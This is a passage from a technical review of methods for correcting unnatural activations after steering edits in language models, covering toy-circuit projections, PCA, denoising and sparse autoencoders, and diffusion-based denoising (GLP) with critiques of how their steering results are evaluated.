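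No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit departs from natural activations outside the null-space, and repeating the edit in varied contexts. They also propose an automatic check that adds the off-manifold part of an edited activation to other natural activations and classifies the departure as harmful if any output changes by more than a set tolerance. In the circuit, the off-manifold part is [0, 0, 0, −0.5] for B1 + δ and [0, 0, 0, 0.5] for B2 + δ. Adding these to A1 and A2 changes the score by up to 0.5 for B1 + δ and up to 0.25 for B2 + δ. With a tolerance below 0.25, the check therefore flags both edits, even though the second leaves the later layers in a natural state.

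### Five corrections of the same edit

Grant and colleagues also correct the edited activations by projecting them onto the convex hull of class A, which contains the natural class A activations and all their weighted averages. Here the hull is the line segment between A1 and A2. Both edited activations land on its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. All three units are then 0, so the score is 0 and the switch to class A disappears. They take this as confirmation that divergence, rather than a mechanism within the manifold, caused the original effect.

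That conclusion depends on the choice of correction. The paper tries only projection onto the class A hull, but the circuit makes it easy to calculate the results of others:

| Correction | Score for B1 + δ | Score for B2 + δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Limit each entry to its natural range across both classes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Project onto the hull of class A | 0 | 0 |
| Project onto the hull of all four natural activations | 0 | 0 |
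| Take the nearest natural activation | tie between A and B | tie between A and B |
| Take the nearest class A activation | 0.25 or 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.5 |

*The class A hull.* The midpoint of the segment is the mean of two genuine class A activations, but the network never produces it. It is the only point on the segment with a score of 0. At every other point, unit 1 or unit 2 is active and the circuit outputs A. If the correction had landed at [0.51, 0.49, 1, 0], the edit would have passed.

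The projection also sends unedited B1 and B2 to this midpoint, as it does B1 + αδ and B2 + αδ for every strength α. The corrected score therefore contains no information about what the edit did. It shows that the class A mean lies exactly on the decision threshold. For B1, switching off unit 3 removes the whole effect, which is better evidence that the edit misleads. For B2, the uncorrected units already match those of A1, and the projection gives no reason to reject the edit.

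Averages of natural activations can be unnatural in real models too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested straight lines between the average activations for each weekday in Llama 3.1 8B. Along these lines, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some of the paper's experiments unrelated tokens became more likely than every relevant answer near the midpoint. A convex hull contains all such lines, so projecting onto it does not prevent an activation from landing on one of these points.

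Projecting onto the hull of all four activations does not assume that the result belongs to class A, and it leaves unedited activations where they are. It moves B1 + δ to the same midpoint and B2 + δ to [⅓, ⅓, 1, ⅓]. Both score 0, which agrees with the paper's conclusion, but the second score comes from another average that the network never produces. That point is the mean of A1, A2 and B2, and it too lies exactly on unit 1's threshold.

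*Natural ranges.* Clipping each entry to its natural minimum and maximum changes only the −0.5 in B1 + δ, which becomes 0. It leaves B2 + δ unchanged because those entries are all between 0 and 1. The correction therefore removes the effect that depends on unit 3 and keeps the one that reproduces A1's units, as an inspection of the units would. It would do less well in general, because it cannot detect an unnatural combination of values that are each within their natural range.

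Replacing an edited activation with the *nearest natural activation* always gives an activation that the network really produces. But A1, A2 and B1 are all at a squared distance of 0.75 from B1 + δ, and all four natural activations are at that distance from B2 + δ. These ties occur when the edit has strength 1. Just below that strength, the unedited activation is nearest, so the correction undoes the edit completely, whereas just above it, A1 and A2 are nearest and the edit appears to succeed.

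Choosing the nearest class A activation breaks the tie between classes and guarantees a positive score. An unedited class B activation would also get a positive score this way, so the score is not evidence that the edit worked.

The class A hull and the nearest class A activation both seem to be reasonable ways to make the result look like class A. In this circuit, using the hull always removes the switch and using the nearest activation always produces it, however strong the edit is. The researcher's choice between these corrections would therefore determine the outcome of the experiment.

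## Correction by autoencoder reconstruction

The corrections of the toy circuit relied on a complete list of its natural activations. A language model has far too many to list, so a correction has to learn from a sample what they look like. An autoencoder does this by learning to compress them into a code with an encoder E and to rebuild them with a decoder D:

P(h + δ) = D(E(h + δ))

The autoencoder's code has limited capacity, so training favours whatever helps to reconstruct natural activations. Ideally, the code would keep the intended part of an edit and discard the unnatural part, but the training objective does not distinguish between them.

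### Linear autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the simplest case. It finds the directions in which natural activations vary most and keeps the first few. If μ is the mean activation and the columns of U are the retained directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the correction is

P(h) = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Subtracting P(h) from P(h + δ) shows what remains of the edit:

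P(h + δ) − P(h) = UUᵀδ

Reconstruction preserves the part of δ inside the retained subspace and removes the rest, whether or not the network uses it. PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, which can differ greatly from how much later layers depend on them. For example, if one entry of the activation vector only ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 but a later layer multiplies it by 1,000, PCA would probably drop that entry, along with any edit that worked by changing it.

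PCA does not correct edits inside the retained subspace, however far they move the activation. It can even make the problem worse. In the toy circuit, PCA with two components maps B1 + δ from [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] to about [0.58, 0.58, 1, −0.42]. The fourth entry is still negative, and unit 3, the hidden pathway, rises from 0.5 to 0.58.

### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise. During training, it receives a natural activation x plus random noise ε and has to return x, so it minimises the average of

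‖r(x + ε) − x‖²

The best possible r returns the average of all natural activations that could have produced its input, weighted by how probable each one is. If natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the noise has variance σ² in every direction, r multiplies an edit along a principal direction with natural variance λ by

λ / (λ + σ²)

This is a gradual version of PCA. With σ² = 1, an edit keeps 99% of its size in directions where the natural variance is 99, half where it is 1, and about 1% where it is 0.01.

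The result is less gradual when natural activations form clusters. Suppose they take only the values −1 and 1, equally often, and σ² = 0.1. The best denoiser is then r(y) = tanh(10y). If an edit changes an activation from −1 to −0.2, the denoiser outputs −0.96, which removes nearly all of the edit. If the edit instead changes it to 0.2, the output is 0.96, close to the other cluster. In both cases, the denoiser treats the edit as noise and moves the activation close to the more probable cluster.

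### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs are the type of autoencoder that interpretability researchers use most. In the standard form, each feature i has a value

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ, weighted by these values, plus a constant:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, where the second term penalises active features and so keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Correcting an activation by replacing it with its reconstruction would therefore discard up to 35% of the variance, even if the activation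 had not been edited.

Another common type, the top-k SAE, keeps the k largest feature values and sets the others to zero. The smallest example has k = 1 and two features, one along each axis. Starting from (3, 0), a researcher adds something along the second axis:

| Edited activation | Reconstruction | Original content | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (3, 0) | kept | erased |
| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | lost | kept |

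The correction removes the weaker edit and restores what was there before, which we can call overwriting. The stronger edit survives but displaces the original content, which it was not meant to change. No edit strength preserves both the edit and the original content. A top-2 SAE would return both activations unchanged, so it would correct neither.

Real SAEs keep many more features, and an edit will usually displace only the weakest of them. But the features still compete in the same way, and the threshold can make the corrected effect jump as the edit gets stronger.

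Sparsity also doesn't limit how large an activation can be. The top-1 SAE returns (0, 400) unchanged, just as it does (0, 4). For any SAE of these types without constant terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten. Reconstruction therefore does a poor job of correcting a steering vector that is just too long, at least when the vector lies along directions that the SAE has learned.

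### Three ways to edit with an SAE

Researchers use SAEs both to make edits and to correct them, and papers describe the two uses in similar terms. Increasing a feature f from its current value z_f to α corresponds to the edit δ = (α − z_f)d_f. Let z be the original code and z′ the code with the new value. The table compares three procedures on the top-1 SAE, starting from h = (3, 0.5), which the SAE reconstructs as (3, 0). The edit raises the second feature from 0 to 4.

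| Procedure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the edited activation | D(E(h + δ)) | (0, 4.5) |
| Edit the code and decode it | D(z′) | (3, 4) |
| Edit the code and restore the error | D(z′) + h − D(z) | (3, 4.5) |

Only reconstructing the edited activation can correct the edit, because no other procedure passes h + δ to the encoder. If natural activations in this example all lie near one axis or the other, this procedure is also the only one that gives a natural-looking result, although it loses the 3.

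*Editing the code* starts by encoding the unedited activation. The decoder then turns the edited code into an activation, even if the encoder would never produce that code. *SAIF* (2025) describes a version that adds a scaled feature direction to the SAE's output. The procedure discards the reconstruction error of h, but it doesn't check whether the new feature value fits the others or has a normal size.

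*Restoring the error* undoes even the passage through the autoencoder. Because the decoder is linear, D(z′) − D(z) equals (α − z_f)d_f, and the formula reduces to

h + (α − z_f)d_f

This is ordinary steering along a feature direction, with a strength that depends on the input. Templeton and colleagues used it to set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Restoring the error leaves the rest of h unchanged, which is useful for a targeted edit, but it does not correct the edited activation.

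In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) denoise the steering vector rather than the steered activation. They multiply the SAE features that best separate two sets of examples, decode, add the reconstruction error back, and compute a steering vector from the modified activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised steering success by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts, with 50 prompts for each. However, the steered activation never passes through the SAE, so it may be as unnatural as before.

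*VERS* (2026) takes a similar approach, using an autoencoder that encodes activations as English text. One network describes an activation in words, the researchers edit the description, and another network turns the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. *VERS* builds a direction from these reconstructions and adds it to the model's own activation at paragraph boundaries. This avoids replacing the activation with a reconstruction, which matters because the autoencoder reconstructs activations from reasoning text much less accurately than those from web pages and chats.

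### Passing the steering vector through an SAE

One can also reconstruct the steering vector alone, as D(E(δ)), before adding it to an activation. Earlier studies had found that reconstructed vectors often lost their effect, for instance in translating English into Spanish. To find out why, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, built a steering vector for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) from 340 pairs of prompts and passed it through an SAE for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

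They then passed a vector of zeros through the same SAE and got an almost identical code. The most active feature had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and the next had values of 36.34 and 35.94. Most of the steering vector's apparent content therefore came from the encoder's constant terms.

The encoder adds these constants to cancel components that natural activations share across all prompts. For example, the average activation is strongly negative along the most active feature, so the encoder adds 86.20. Subtraction removes the shared components from a difference-in-means vector, and lengthening the vector to a normal size doesn't restore them, so the constants have nothing to cancel.

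The second problem is that steering vectors also need to reduce some features, but SAE feature values cannot be negative. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that lacked the behaviour, so the vector should reduce them. The SAE sets these reductions to zero or represents them as increases in other features. For example, one feature that the vector should have reduced points almost opposite to a second feature (cosine −0.82). The SAE represented the second feature as active, although it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

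Neither result transfers directly to correcting an edited activation. The sum h + δ still contains the shared components of h, which the constants can cancel. It can also express a reduction in a feature, as long as the feature was active before the edit. If a feature has the value 3 and the edit lowers it by 2, the SAE can represent the remaining 1. However, strong steering can easily push a feature below zero, which the SAE cannot represent.

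Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, address the mismatch by training an SAE on steering vectors. They pair each activation from the positive examples with its nearest neighbour among the negative ones, and train on the differences. They also leave out the decoder's constant term, so each reconstruction is a sum of learned directions. In a vector for unsafe answers, they found directions related to refusal, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. However, this SAE only learns what typical edits look like, and a typical edit can still produce an unnatural activation when added to the wrong h.

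### What reconstruction changes when nobody has made an edit

A perfect correction would return h when δ = 0. The change a correction makes in this case is its zero-dose drift, which for an SAE equals the reconstruction error.

Drift makes a model's predictions worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced activations with reconstructions in nine language models, and prediction loss rose by between 0.080 nats (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.238 nats (Pythia-6.9B). This means the probability the models gave the actual next token fell by 8% to 21%, as a geometric average. Restoring the activations' first principal component after reconstruction made the increase in loss 44% smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, but at most 11% smaller in the other models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result in which reconstruction harmed performance about as much as training the model with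 only 10% of the compute.

It is less clear whether these errors are unusually harmful for their size. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than a random shift of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this but argued that the comparison was unfair because natural activations don't vary equally in all directions. When they shifted activations along the difference between two other activations, the effect was generally closer to that of reconstruction. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but results at other layers varied considerably. The errors therefore look much like ordinary variation between activations. This is reassuring about the SAE but not about the correction, because ordinary variation carries information about the prompt.

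In another GPT-2 experiment, the model responded to reconstructions much as it did to natural activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded where the model responded most sharply. This happened at about step 41 when the target was a natural activation or a reconstruction, and at about step 52 when it was random. Grant and colleagues found a shift in the distribution of reconstructions, but a shift can be small enough for later layers to respond almost normally.

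*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, so the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct is not random noise. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found that removing the errors from the residual stream destroyed the performance of a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2 2B. The errors may have carried information that the circuit needs, or later layers may have failed because their input had become unusual. Either way, an experimenter who corrected an edit with such an SAE could mistake the damage from reconstruction for an effect of the edit.

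Drift can also improve behaviour. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, trained 48 crosscoders, which are SAE-like autoencoders that encode the activations of two models together. The models were Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Half of the crosscoders' training samples came from tool-use data. Without any edit, reconstruction raised the share of prompts on which the tool-trained model named a correct tool from 19% to 50.1%, averaged over the crosscoders. The base model's share rose from 0% to 6.8%.

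Suppose someone had steered the trained model towards tool use, corrected the result with one of these crosscoders, and compared it with the ordinary model. A steering vector with no effect would have appeared to add about 31 percentage points. The comparison has to be between D(E(h + δ)) and D(E(h)), so that both sides include the drift.

A low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee low drift in behaviour. Across the 48 crosscoders, training error had a correlation of only 0.08 with the trained model's gain. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs on Gemma-3 1B and similarly found correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 between reconstruction error and two measures of how badly the SAEs' feature effects predicted behaviour when combined.

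### Removing objects from generated images

The most detailed evidence on the effects of editing an SAE's code and decoding it comes from image generators. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied methods that stop a generator from drawing a given object, such as a horse. The generators are diffusion models, but here they are the networks being edited, not the models used to correct edits. Each activation represents one patch of the image, and an SAE detects which patches contain the object.

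Two of the methods add a negative multiple of the object's feature direction to the original activation. The other two, SAeUron and SAEmnesia, multiply the object's features by a negative number and replace the activation with the decoded result. Cassano and colleagues measured how many activation values and vector lengths fell outside the original distribution at the median strength and used a vision-language model to count images with visible artefacts.

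| Method | Type of edit | Values outside | Lengths outside | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | decoded replacement | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | decoded replacement | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | displacement | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | displacement | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without any edit, artefacts appeared in 1–2% of images. The methods use different SAEs and edit strengths, and the last also uses a different generator, so we cannot tell from the table whether displacement or replacement is better. The results do show that decoding fails to keep activations natural. This is because the formula allows negative feature values, which the encoder never outputs and the decoder was never trained on. Cassano and colleagues did not test the remaining procedure, which uses the SAE to encode the activation again after the edit.

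They propose using the SAE only to find the object. Their method overwrites each detected patch, and usually its immediate neighbours, with an activation from elsewhere in the same image. Artefacts fell to between 8% and 22.5%. The removal success rate fell slightly for SAeUron (from 87.2% to 85.4%) and SAEmnesia (from 94.7% to 91.4%), but rose sharply for G-SAE (from 78.1% to 94.0%). It stayed at about 14% with the SDXL Turbo SAE, so most of the cleaner images still contained the object. In a separate comparison with SAEmnesia, when people preferred one method's images, they chose the new method's 95.5% of the time.

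The generator has just computed every inserted activation, so each one is reachable by the earlier definitions, but it may not be natural in context, which probably explains some of the remaining artefacts. Context also affects whether the edit works. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the detected patches, removal with SAeUron's detector succeeded 49.1% of the time, apparently because the surrounding patches still contained information about the object.

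## Correction by diffusion denoising

An autoencoder corrects an activation by compressing it, which discards some information, and then reconstructing it. A diffusion denoiser adds random noise to the activation, then replaces the detail obscured by the noise with values common in natural activations. A higher noise level t obscures more detail, so researchers can adjust the strength of the correction by changing t.

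### The procedure in image editing

The method comes from image editing. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) turns a user's rough picture, such as a scene painted in a few coloured strokes or a photograph with a patch pasted in, into a realistic one. It adds noise to the picture, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs. A moderate amount of noise hides the flat texture of the paint but not the layout of the strokes, so the model fills in photographic texture and keeps the user's layout.

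With no noise, the output is the user's picture, and with pure noise it is a random realistic image. Between these extremes, more noise made the outputs more realistic and less faithful. Meng and colleagues measured realism by comparing the set of outputs with a set of real images, and faithfulness by the squared distance between each output and the user's picture. Noise levels between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. A completely white picture needs more noise, because even the closest realistic images are far from it.

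Meng and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the output can move. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the squared distance from the input is, with high probability, at most about

σ²(Cσ² + d)

where C limits the size of the denoiser's output, and smaller terms are left out. This is a weak guarantee for activations. With 4,096 dimensions and σ = 1, it allows a movement of at least 64, roughly the distance of a natural activation from the mean when every entry has unit variance. A correction could stay within the limit and still remove an edit as large as everything that distinguishes one activation from the average.

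In a stroke painting, the part the user wants is coarse and the flaws are in the fine detail, so moderate noise hides mostly flaws. In an edited activation, the intended change may lie in a direction that even a small amount of noise hides, while the side effects are large enough to remain detectable. It is also impossible to tell whether the intended change has survived just by looking at the activation, as one can with the layout of a painting.

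### How GLP learns to remove noise

Luo and colleagues, who presented GLP at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, train their denoiser by flow matching. Each training example starts with a natural activation z₀ and a vector ε of Gaussian noise. The two are mixed at a random noise level t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

As t rises, z_t moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, with constant velocity ε − z₀. The denoiser receives only z_t and t and has to predict this velocity. If û is its prediction, training minimises the average of

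‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

Suppose one entry of the activation is 2 and its noise is −1. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. Going back to t = 0 at that velocity adds 1.5 and recovers the original 2. But an activation entry of 0 with noise of 1 also gives a mixture of 0.5, with a velocity of 1. The denoiser cannot distinguish the two cases from this entry alone, so it has to use the other entries and what it has learned about which combinations occur. Its best prediction is the average velocity over the possibilities that remain.

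One large step at this average velocity would return the average of all the natural activations that could have produced z_t, as the best denoising autoencoder does. That average can itself be unnatural. GLP instead takes many small steps and predicts a new velocity after each one, so it can reach a single plausible activation.

The denoiser is a stack of MLP blocks like those in Llama, with an extra input for t. It has no attention layers because it processes one token's activation at a time. Luo and colleagues trained it on a billion activations from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using every token position except the start-of-document marker. They took activations from the middle layer of each language model (layer 7 of Llama 1B and layer 15 of Llama 8B). They found in early experiments that the denoiser had to be much wider than the activations, so they made it twice as wide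 and expanded it by another factor of two inside each block. The largest denoiser for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the language model. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

### Correcting an edited activation

The correction applies SDEdit's idea to the edited activation:

1. Add the steering vector to get h + αv.
2. Standardise each entry by subtracting its natural mean and dividing by its natural standard deviation.
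3. Mix the result with an equal share of Gaussian noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Run the denoiser through 20 evenly spaced noise levels from 0.5 down to 0.
5. Reverse the standardisation and pass the result to the next layer.

After the third step, the noise in each entry has the same variance as natural activations. How much of the edit remains depends on t and on how widely natural activations vary along v. In simple cases, one can calculate this amount.

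SDEdit adds new noise at every step, but GLP adds noise only once and then denoises deterministically. The correction still depends on that initial random noise, so correcting the same edited activation twice gives two different results. Experiments should therefore repeat each correction with new noise, because a single correction mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the noise.

The correction also takes a lot of computation. With 20 noise levels, the denoiser runs 19 times per token. The denoiser for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so these runs take roughly eight times as much computation as the language model needs for that token.

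### How well GLP models unedited activations

Luo and colleagues first checked whether GLP had learned the natural distribution. They generated 50,000 activations from pure noise, using 1,000 steps for each, and measured the Fréchet distance to 50,000 real ones. For comparison, they measured the distance for reconstructions from existing SAEs, an easier task because SAEs start from real activations. The distance between two sets of real activations is the lowest either method could be expected to reach.

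| Language model | Floor | SAE reconstructions | Smallest GLP | Largest GLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 | 5.93 |

On Llama 1B, the largest GLP closes 82% of the gap between the SAE and the floor. The single GLP for Llama 8B, the model used in most of the steering experiments, closes only 23%. Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones, partly because the two sets overlap when plotted along their first two principal components. But SAE reconstructions also overlap with real activations in such a plot, so the plot doesn't show the differences measured by the Fréchet distance.

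A second test measures zero-dose drift. Luo and colleagues took unedited activations from ordinary text, used GLP to noise them to t = 0.5 and denoise them, and measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the results replaced the original activations. The text was 2,048 passages of up to 128 tokens, none of which were in either model's training data.

| Language model | Rise in loss with SAE | Rise in loss with GLP |
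|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Base | 0.1976 | 0.0513 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.2224 | 0.0860 |

If the losses are in nats, as is usual, GLP lowered the probability of the actual next token in the base model by about 5%, compared with about 18% for the SAE. Both were trained on the base model's activations and did somewhat worse on the version trained to follow instructions.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE does worse because it gives up accuracy for sparsity, and so produces less natural activations. That may be right, but the comparison depends on t. At t = 0, GLP would return its input unchanged and so have no drift. The result shows that GLP disturbs natural activations relatively little at the noise level used for steering, but not that it repairs edited activations better than an SAE does, because the activations tested had not been edited.

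### Steering with GLP

The steering experiments measured how strongly the output expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was, with and without GLP, at a range of steering strengths.

| Target | Language model | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random SAE features | Llama 8B Base | 5 instructions per feature | LLM judge, 0–2 |
| Evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas | Llama 8B Instruct | 20 questions per persona, 10 answers each | LLM judge, 0–100 |
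| Positive sentiment | Llama 1B | 100 neutral openings | LLM judge, 0–2 |
| Positive and negative sentiment | Llama 8B Base | 1,000 openings | sentiment classifier and likelihood |

Stronger steering usually makes outputs express more of the concept but read less fluently. The best achievable combinations of concept and fluency scores form a curve called the Pareto frontier. On Llama 8B, GLP moved this frontier outward for the SAE features, all three personas and both sentiments, so the corrected outputs expressed more of the concept at the same fluency.

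In the last experiment, Luo and colleagues measured fluency by the probability Llama itself assigned to the text. Like perplexity, this measure tends to give better scores to repetitive text, which uncorrected steering often produced. For example, it continued the opening "as a young child," with "I was a very good student" three times in a row. The measure therefore probably favoured the uncorrected text, which makes GLP's advantage more convincing.

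The Llama 1B experiment tested whether better denoisers give better steering. Training loss followed a power law in the amount of computation C:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

Each 60-fold increase in computation halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52. The floor is above zero because the velocity contains random noise that no network can fully predict. As the loss fell, the concept and fluency scores both rose. This is some of the best evidence that the learned distribution matters, because all the denoisers received the same amount of noise, and merely weakening the steering would have raised fluency but lowered the concept score. However, each score is based on only 100 continuations of 20 tokens per steering strength.

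GLP helped mainly when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Luo and colleagues therefore averaged the scaling results over strengths from 1 to 2, where 1 means equal length. A weaker edit probably leaves less to correct, but the correction still adds its own drift.

### What a better frontier shows

If GLP only weakened every edit by the same factor, it could not have moved the frontier outward on the evil persona. Suppose it turned αv into ⅔αv for every activation. Steering at strength 3 with GLP would then give the same outputs as steering at strength 2 without it, and every corrected result would lie on the old frontier. Those two settings did have the same fluency score on the evil persona, 34 out of 100, but the frontier still moved outward.

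A correction could move the frontier between concept score and fluency outward just by weakening edits on the prompts where they cause trouble. Suppose half of the prompts stay fluent at any strength, the other half become garbled above strength 1, and the concept score equals the strength. Steering every prompt at strength 2 gives a concept score of 2 but garbles half the text. Steering every prompt at strength 1 gives a score of 1 with no garbled text. Reducing the strength from 2 to 1 only for the fragile prompts gives an average score of 1.5 with no garbled text, which neither uniform strength can match. Such a correction would be useful for control, but it would not mean that the edit had become natural.

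Another possible explanation is the activation's length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied the direction and length of steered activations separately in seven language models. They rotated each activation until its cosine with the steering direction reached a set value, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. At the strongest rotation, to a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Modest increases in length reduced perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 with little change in the steering effect.

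Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a long component along the steering direction leaves too little room for the rest of the activation's content. If the activation has a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, its perpendicular component has 71% of the activation's original length. Making the whole activation 20% longer raises this to 86%. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that fluency improved when the steered activation was restored to its original length and its component along the steering vector was kept within limits. The two results favour different lengths, but neither method needs a model of natural activations.

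GLP changes direction and length together, and Luo and colleagues compare it only with uncorrected steering. A useful control would keep the direction of h + αv and copy only the length of the corrected activation. If this gave the same frontier, the denoiser would be using a lot of computation just to choose a length. Some evidence suggests it does more. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) restored the original length of a protein model's steered activations before applying GLP, and the correction still made steering more effective, although GLP could have changed the length again.

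Changing the language model can also improve the frontier. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) applies the test protocol of Luo and colleagues to a transformer whose layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code. This transformer's highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and its fluency fell more slowly as steering became stronger. The paper attributes this to later layers discarding the unnatural part of the edit. The result is consistent with unnatural activations causing some of the damage, but it does not show that a separate denoiser is the best way to remove them.

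The two scores also don't measure whether the output still answers the prompt. The 0–2 scale comes from *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark that scores concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction separately and calls this three-part scoring crucial. Luo and colleagues plot only concept and fluency. In one of their examples, the prompt asks the model to solve a cubic equation while steering pushes it towards proper nouns and dates. The model lists multiple-choice options without GLP. With GLP, it tells a story about someone who published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983. The second output expresses the concept better and is more fluent, but neither output solves the equation.

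Their persona examples are more favourable to GLP. Without GLP, the model steered towards evil answers a question about privacy in the digital age with a ramble about supreme knowledge and the destruction of machines. With GLP, its answer gloats about watching users click and swipe, which at least concerns privacy. A few chosen examples are not enough to show whether GLP usually preserves the prompt's content.

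Experiments with other steering methods show that a plot of concept against fluency can miss much of the damage steering does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 methods, not including GLP, with 15 metrics. For English prompts on Gemma-2-2B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2 and lowered fluency by only 0.07, but it lowered relevance by 0.48. FLAS, which moves activations along a learned flow, raised the concept score by 1.06 and lowered fluency by 0.15 and relevance by 0.67. Both would look nearly free of side effects on a plot of concept against fluency. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects, no steering method got a higher concept score than simple prompting without also having worse side effects.

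Relevance scores would still not show that an edit changed only the intended variable. Suppose someone steers towards positive sentiment while the model writes about a railway, and the correction replaces the activation with one typical of enthusiastic book reviews. The text might become positive and fluent, raising its scores for both. A relevance score might catch the change of subject, but it could easily miss a smaller change, such as a different date or speaker. A small change may be acceptable to someone who just wants cheerful text, but it matters when testing whether a direction represents sentiment, because the correction has changed a second variable.

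### Diffusion loss as a measure of typicality

A trained GLP can also score activations without correcting them. One mixes noise into an activation and measures the loss, which is the denoiser's error in predicting the velocity. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss might flag unusual activations, as it does for images. Hinjos and Urcelay use the loss this way for protein models. Unlike Fréchet distance, the loss scores each activation separately, and unlike Mahalanobis distance, it can account for clusters and curved shapes.

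A low loss is harder to interpret. Suppose that standardised natural activations have D independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1. At t = 0.5, activation and noise have the same distribution and the same weight in the mixture, so the best prediction of the velocity is zero. The expected loss per entry for an activation z₀ is then

1 + ‖z₀‖² / D

A typical activation has a squared length of about D and a loss of about 2. An activation twice as long has a loss of 5, so the test correctly flags it. The mean activation is also atypical, but its loss is only 1, the lowest possible. An unusually low loss should therefore count as a warning too.

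The loss is also a poor measure of GLP's own corrections, because the same network is used to make the corrections and to score them. If it has learned the wrong distribution, it will produce wrong activations and give them good scores. A separately trained denoiser, or the response of later layers, would be a more independent check.

### Separate tokens and lost information

GLP corrects each token position separately, with separate noise for each. A steering vector adds the same shift at every position, but the corrected shifts will differ between positions. The correction can therefore make each activation typical on its own without making it natural in context. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest modelling several tokens together.

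Each GLP is also normally trained for only one layer. Luo and colleagues trained one version on all 16 layers of Llama 1B. At the middle layer, its Fréchet distance was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a denoiser trained only on that layer.

The noise also hides some of the prompt's content, and this loss is harder to fix. SDEdit lets users mask regions of an image that must stay the same, which works because a face and the wall behind it occupy different pixels. Each entry of an activation mixes many facts, so a mask can't separate the content to keep from the rest in the same way.

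Luo and colleagues propose conditioning the denoiser on a clean activation but don't specify which one. If the denoiser receives a clean copy of its target activation during training, it can learn to copy that input. After an edit, it would then copy the unnatural parts of h + δ too. If it instead receives the unedited activation h, it has the prompt's full content, but the most natural activation given h is h itself, and returning h would undo the edit. The denoiser would also need information about what the edit was meant to change, such as the verbal description that *UniSteer* (2026) uses to guide its flow.

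## How much of an edit survives denoising

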